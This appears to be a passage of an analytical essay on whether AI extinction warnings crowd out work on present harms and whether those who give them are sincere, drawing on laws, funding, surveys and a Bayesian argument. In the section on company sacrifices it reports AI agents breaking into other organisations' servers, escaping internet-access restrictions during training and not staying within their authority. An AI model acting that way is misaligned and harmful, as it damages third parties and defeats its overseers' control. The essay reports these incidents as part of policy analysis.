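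From December 2026, the amending law also bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Around the turn of the year, Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced sexualised pictures of real women and children, causing widespread outrage. European lawmakers thus added a ban on a present harm while public debate about extinction continued, and they seem to have responded to victims and newspapers much as they would have without that debate. Bias in hiring rarely causes a public scandal, which may help explain why they were willing to wait on it.

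### American legislatures

In the United States, more states have passed laws on present harms from AI than on catastrophe, the opposite of what we would expect if extinction warnings had taken over lawmaking. Most states now have laws on deepfakes in elections or pornography, while only a few, including California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. In May 2025 Trump also signed the federal Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made by AI.

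The law on AI in employment has moved more slowly. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have been liable if their use of AI leads to discrimination. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. In August 2025, after businesses and the governor complained about its cost, the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people.

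Two weeks before that veto, he had signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risks. On the day of the veto, he also signed a bill on companion chatbots that tries to protect children and people at risk of suicide. He objected that the employment bill's requirements were too broad. Over the two years, he signed measures that affected businesses narrowly and vetoed ones that affected them more widely, whichever kind of harm they addressed. Taken alone, SB 53 and the employment veto suggest that he put extinction risk ahead of present harms, while his 2024 decisions suggest the opposite.

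The most direct attack on rules about present harms came from the Trump administration. In January 2025 the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and his order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Extinction warnings are probably not to blame for these decisions, since the administration's AI adviser, David Sacks, rejected them.

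The warnings might have contributed less directly, by persuading officials that AI would decide the balance of power with China, a concern raised in the Nature editorial. That belief could have made every kind of regulation seem too risky. But the prospect of economic growth and military power would have appealed to the administration anyway, and the same order also threatened state laws on catastrophic risks.

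### Who pays for what

The grants that Grunewald listed rose after the warnings. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's research institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. The MacArthur Foundation, another large funder, increased its support for a group called AI for the People, but Grunewald listed no new MacArthur grant to DAIR after one of $1 million in 2021.

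Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings, but more money has followed. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public, and in October 2025 a group of ten, including MacArthur and Ford, announced $500 million over five years for similar aims. Such totals can include money the foundations would have spent anyway, and ChatGPT made every AI-related subject easier to fund. The figures make it implausible that funding for present harms collapsed, but they can't show whether it would have grown faster without the warnings.

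AlgorithmWatch complains that the other side receives "outsized" resources. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. That is far more than DAIR has received, but it is a loss to work on present harms only if that work would otherwise have got the money. Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so if it had not been worried about extinction, it might have bought more mosquito nets. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, whom Jecker and colleagues quote, named that alternative when she asked, "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?"

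Displacement is more likely where a fixed budget has to cover both kinds of work. Loi and colleagues say that work on extinction takes up so much of the funding for alignment research that researchers can neglect immediate dangers, such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions. A company's safety team also has a set number of staff, so assigning engineers to study how a future model might escape leaves fewer to study how today's model talks to lonely teenagers. Companies rarely publish figures on how they divide this work, so outsiders can't easily check.

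### Do the worries compete or reinforce each other?

Swoboda and colleagues think that concern about extinction can increase concern about other harms, because anyone who asks how AI might cause a disaster has to consider many routes to it, including misuse and flawed systems. Some laws would also help with both. An auditor with access to a model can test it for bias as well as for knowledge of biological weapons, and a company that must pay for the damage its product causes has a reason to prevent damage of every size. Narayanan, who no longer argues that extinction warnings distract either individuals or institutions, says that the AI safety and AI ethics communities have repeatedly benefited from each other's campaigns since Biden's order, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

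Being linked can also hurt both the people who warn of extinction and the people who work on present harms. Some who fear extinction complain that work on bias has turned Republicans against the word "safety", which they hear as a demand for censorship. Biden's executive order on AI covered both concerns, and Trump revoked the whole order.

To test whether extinction warnings draw attention and resources away from present harms, researchers could count the hearings, bills, enforcement staff and grants that each institution devotes to those harms every month, starting before 2023. They could then check how the numbers changed after sudden waves of warnings, such as those of May 2023 and September 2026. They would need to record amounts as well as shares, and compare both with the figures for a subject that ChatGPT made popular but extinction warnings did not, such as AI in education.

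Comparing Texas and California could help test the two theories. Texas's legislature normally meets for 140 days every other year, while California's sits for most of the year. If the two concerns compete for legislators' time, a wave of extinction warnings during a session should hurt bills on present harms more in Texas than in California. If the concerns reinforce each other, such bills should do better in both states. Funders could provide even better evidence by releasing the applications on present harms that they rejected and the projects they funded instead.

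## Do those who warn believe it, and how much should their interests count against them?

Sam Altman began warning of extinction before he had an AI product to sell, which we would not expect if he didn't believe the warnings and made them for gain. In February 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Less than a week later he asked governments to regulate it. OpenAI did not exist until that December and had no commercial product until 2020.

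Private emails are better evidence of belief than blog posts, because their writers aren't addressing customers. Several of Altman's became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 he told Musk that nobody could realistically stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with the technology belonging to the world through some kind of non-profit. He said the project would support all regulation. A month later he proposed that safety be "a first-class requirement".

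The emails also show some self-interest. Altman was courting a rich man who already feared AI, and he proposed that the project's staff should earn start-up-style rewards if it worked. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, asked him by email whether building such an AI was truly his main motivation. Altman had also told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He evidently saw both the danger and the business opportunity from the start, so he is unlikely to have invented the danger to sell ChatGPT. But this doesn't show how strongly he still believed in it by 2023, when OpenAI had become a large business.

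### Those who left and those who stayed

Neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio had an AI company to promote when they signed the 2023 extinction statement. Hinton had left Google that month, saying he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company. He was 75, so he gave up less than a younger man would have. But his fame rests on the methods he was warning about, and he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He also claims less precision than a salesman might. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* quotes him on the chance of extinction: "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

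Bengio is a professor in Montreal. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI systems, with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. LawZero's appeal to donors depends on the danger being serious, so Bengio has an interest too, though a scientist of his standing could earn far more at a frontier developer.

Some employees have risked more. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but his refusal is still evidence of his sincerity because he expected to lose them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, according to NDTV.

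Coxon also made almost the opposite of the bad-faith charge. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of playing down the power of what they were building. If he is right, the public warnings are weaker than the private ones. Outsiders have only his word for this, though the founding emails do show that one executive had voiced the fear in private.

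Others who share the fear have stayed at AI developers or joined them. Paul Christiano accepted a seat on OpenAI's board in the same week that he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, asked current and former staff of three frontier developers why they stayed. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. When marketing came up, his colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a frontier developer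 pays her.

Nanda's answer is coherent, but it also lets him keep his job. A person in his position has a strong incentive to overestimate how much his own work helps, whether or not he is right about the danger. The interviews also can't show how common such fears are, because Palisade found people through its own contacts, safety teams are overrepresented, and Palisade had published only 12 of its 22 recordings.

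Speaking out also brings rewards, including attention. One post by Coxon, a 27-year-old engineer, had 24.1 million views within two days. Some people who warn go on to write books, run non-profits or advise governments. These rewards could attract insincere people and also make sincere ones more alarmist, as Andrew Ng argued. They are a poor explanation for Hinton and Bengio's warnings, because both men had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

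### Bengio's replies to sceptics

Bengio has done more than most to explain his reasons. In July 2024 he published a long blog essay answering about a dozen arguments against taking the danger seriously. To people who expect superhuman AI to be decades away, he replied that nobody knows when it will arrive, and that governments can't wait for certainty because they may need years to agree on laws and treaties. To people who trust companies to build only well-behaved systems, he replied that nobody yet knows how to make a superhuman system act as its developers intend, and that a company's profit motive can conflict with public safety.

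He also rejected the comparison with Pascal's wager because he thinks there are serious reasons to believe the probability of an AI catastrophe is not tiny. He accepted that people can disagree about how likely it is.

Most of these replies show only that a sceptic's argument fails to rule out the danger, not that it is likely. A reader could accept them all and still put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent. But she can assess the replies without deciding whether to trust Bengio, whereas Hubinger gave little reasoning for his figure of over 10 per cent.

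Bengio has also admitted that he paid little attention to these dangers for years, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. An AI researcher can therefore have an interest in doubting the warnings as well as in believing them.

### What have employees and companies given up?

The largest collective act by employees is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Many signatories presumably own shares or options whose value depends on rapid growth, so the letter is hard to explain as salesmanship. But signing required little sacrifice. An employer can't easily punish a thousand people at once, the signatories lose nothing unless the government grants the request, and nobody had to stop work to sign.

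OpenAI has given up more. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, it suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

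These decisions were expensive. OpenAI was holding back a model while Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. But a company whose directors thought extinction was nonsense might have done the same. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, a US senator had opened an investigation, and few businesses want to buy an agent that ignores its limits. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra only six days after it restarted its largest run.

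Anthropic's conduct follows a similar pattern. It suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after its models breached three organisations during tests. Pausing before any incident, because of what a future model might do, would be better evidence that a company believes in extinction risk. Anthropic promised something close to that in 2023, when it pledged to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

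Anthropic may never have meant the pledge, or it may have meant it in 2023 and later concluded that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would overtake it. It would have acted the same way in either case, so we can't tell from the change which is true. But Anthropic can no longer cite the pledge as evidence of its sincerity, because it withdrew the promise before keeping it had required a sacrifice comparable to a long pause.

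Not everyone who fears extinction accepts the argument that a company must keep up with its rivals. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at roughly one in two, says that companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop on their own. Continued racing therefore counts against the companies, but it is mostly evidence of poor judgement or a lack of courage, not of insincerity, because people can believe that something is harmful and still do it, as many do when they fly despite believing that it harms the climate.

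### What do other researchers think?

If the fear were mainly company marketing, we would expect it to be rare among researchers with nothing to sell. AI Impacts, a group focused on existential risk, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences since 2016. In the first survey, six years before ChatGPT, respondents' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent.

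Later rounds asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median was again 5 per cent in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. In December 2024 it was 10 per cent, with a mean of 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the estimates were 1 per cent or lower and a quarter were 25 per cent or higher, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

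The survey is good evidence that the fear extends well beyond company executives. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. The survey is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because only about a tenth of the people invited responded and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In the December 2024 round, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they did not give an even chance that machines could automate every occupation until 2098. In 2023, people who answered a version of the risk question about humans losing control of AI gave a median of 10 per cent, twice the median for AI catastrophe of any kind, even though the broader question includes the narrower one.

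Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underestimate how robust the method is.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked a different question and got what looks like the opposite result. In June and July 2024, for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they surveyed more than 4,000 people who had published AI papers, asking "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and letting them answer in their own words. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4 per cent were about existential risk. Malicious use (10.6 per cent), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1) all came up more often, and so did hype (5.1).

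The 3 per cent reported in the news slightly understates the concern, because O'Donovan and colleagues put worries about alignment and control in a separate category, with 4.0 per cent. An answer could belong to both categories, so together they cover at most 7.4 per cent. The question also made people choose one worry. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let 272 experts choose three areas of risk for 2025 to 2030, only 26.8 per cent chose the most popular area, weapons and cyberattacks.

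Even so, the two surveys are hard to reconcile. About half of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10 per cent or more, and we might expect most people who believed that to name it as their greatest worry. The samples differed, which could explain part of the gap. Perhaps some people think the danger is too distant to worry about, or can't feel as much worry as something so large would warrant. But some respondents may have given a number only because they were asked for one, without firmly believing it. If so, the median of 10 per cent should carry less weight than it would if all 1,489 answers were considered judgements.

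Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. Their opinions formed two groups. Some see AI as a tool that people can always turn off, and others see future AI as an agent that will try to preserve itself. Although 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent thought people generally overstate them. Many were barely familiar with the arguments, and 63 per cent had either never heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's point about secondary goals, or had only heard the name.

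Experts who were less familiar with the research tended to be less concerned, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing it. But the correlation is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. Field had participants read short texts, including warnings by prominent researchers, and found no clear change in their opinions.

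In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed more than academics that the risks are overstated, though the industry group numbered only about 14. In the much larger University College London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. If working in industry generally led people to exaggerate the danger, we would expect the opposite. Most of these companies don't build frontier models, though, so the result may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

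### How much is an interested warning worth?

A speaker's motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, agreed about what AI could currently do and agreed that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure to control it. The answers to those two questions don't depend on who pays the speaker, and evidence could bear on both.

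Motives matter when we have to take someone's word. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's unreleased models or its safety plans, so they have to rely on what its employees say about them. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a speaker's interest should reduce the value of their testimony.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. Out of 1,000 worlds like ours, she would expect 100 to be dangerous and the other 900 to be safe. A speaker who profits from fear will probably warn in either case. If he does so with probability 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it isn't, he warns in 90 of the dangerous worlds and 540 of the safe ones. Only 90 of the 630 worlds with a warning are dangerous, so his warning should raise her estimate from 10 to about 14 per cent.

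Now suppose someone gives up a fortune. Few people would do that even if the danger were real, and far fewer would if it weren't. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.03 respectively, it happens in 30 of the dangerous worlds and 27 of the safe ones, so her estimate rises to about 53 per cent.

| What the reader learns | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Her estimate afterwards |
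|---|---|---|---|
| An interested speaker warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| The same speaker doesn't warn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3% |
| Someone pays a high price to warn | 0.3 | 0.03 | 53% |
| The same, if sincere mistakes are common | 0.3 | 0.15 | 18% |

All these probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how the ratio between the two probabilities determines how far the estimate moves. A warning from someone with an interest in giving it is still evidence, as long as he is more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. We would learn more from his silence than from his warning, because his silence would be more surprising.

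The last row is there because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. Many followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away possessions or left their crops in the field because they expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. A sacrifice is strong evidence that a person believes something, but how far it supports the belief itself depends on how good the person's judgement is. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose most of his wealth is very strong evidence against the bad-faith charge, but it adds much less to his published arguments as evidence of extinction risk.

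Warnings from people at the frontier developers also shouldn't be counted as independent evidence, because these people read the same papers, talk to one another and often learned about the danger from the same few writers. The 1,100 signatures on the employees' letter are therefore much weaker evidence than 1,100 independent opinions would be. A reader who treated ten interested speakers as independent, each with the ratio in the first row, would overcount the evidence and raise her estimate from 10 to about 87 per cent.

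A critic who discounts Altman's fear because of his interests should also discount the confidence of Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and of Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies. If Huang began to warn of extinction, or Bengio announced that he no longer believed in the risk, that would be more surprising, and so more informative, than their current statements.

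### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, says that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having because missing a real one is so dangerous, while criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

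Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. On the day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied its booster rockets, argued for hours that launching was too dangerous because rubber seals called O-rings might fail in the cold. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but a NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" The managers gave way, and the seven people on board died. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. The engineers' estimate was much closer, as NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

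Price suggests the safety record of airlines, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone. By that standard, the motives of those who warn hardly matter. Even if the researchers' median estimate of 10 per cent were a thousand times too high, the risk would be one in 10,000, which is still a thousand times Price's limit.

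He uses the principle against the Nature editorial of June 2023, which dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". He argues that its editors couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss leading AI scientists' concerns with the certainty that such a large danger requires, and he calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless". He also objects to their questioning the scientists' motives, since people who dislike a warning often attack whoever gives it. This answers the editorial's claim that the concern isn't serious, but not its claim that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms, which could be true even if the machine were dangerous.

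The comparison with Challenger has limits, some of which Price acknowledges. The engineers had designed the part they expected to fail, whereas nobody has built the AI system that people fear, and AI experts disagree about the danger. Precaution was also unusually easy in 1986, because NASA could have waited for a warmer day. Nobody knows how long AI developers would have to wait, or how they would know the danger had passed.

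A more general objection is known as Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger threatens to use magic to torture trillions of people unless you hand over your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if any probability matters when the harm is large enough, he can name a number of victims that obliges you to hand it over. Price replies that decision-makers have to rely on the experts who raise a concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny".

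That reply works only if the claimed probabilities deserve some trust, so the speaker's motives still matter. Someone who knows that people take large dangers seriously even at low probabilities has a reason to warn of extinction instead of, say, a serious cyberattack. The best safeguard is to rely on people who gain little from the answer. The AI Impacts surveys help because most of their respondents work outside the frontier developers. Even if their median estimate is badly inflated, a corrected figure would still be far higher than the odds that the mugger in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment has magic powers.

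Taking unlikely dangers seriously also produces many false alarms. If experts rightly warn about 100 different dangers, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening, about 99 of the warnings will look foolish afterwards. Emergency rooms can tolerate this because patients keep coming, but the public may stop listening. Experts could protect their credibility by stating how uncertain they are and what they expect to see by a given date, so that people don't take a warning as a promise that the event will happen.

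Acting on a wrong warning can also do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a strain of swine flu after a soldier died of it. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine caused a rare paralysing illness in some people. OpenAI may be another example, since Altman and others founded it to make AI safe, and it then sped up the race to build AI.

The probability of extinction needed to justify a precaution therefore depends on how much harm the precaution would do. Suppose that halting AI development worldwide for ten years would delay medicines that could save a million lives a year. The halt would lead to 10 million deaths, equal to one in 800 of the people alive today. A halt that removed a tenth of the risk of extinction would save more lives than it lost only if that risk was above 1.25 per cent. At least a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest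 survey would be below that threshold, and about half would be far above it. Independent safety tests would do much less harm, so they would be worth having at a probability that most of the sceptical researchers would accept.
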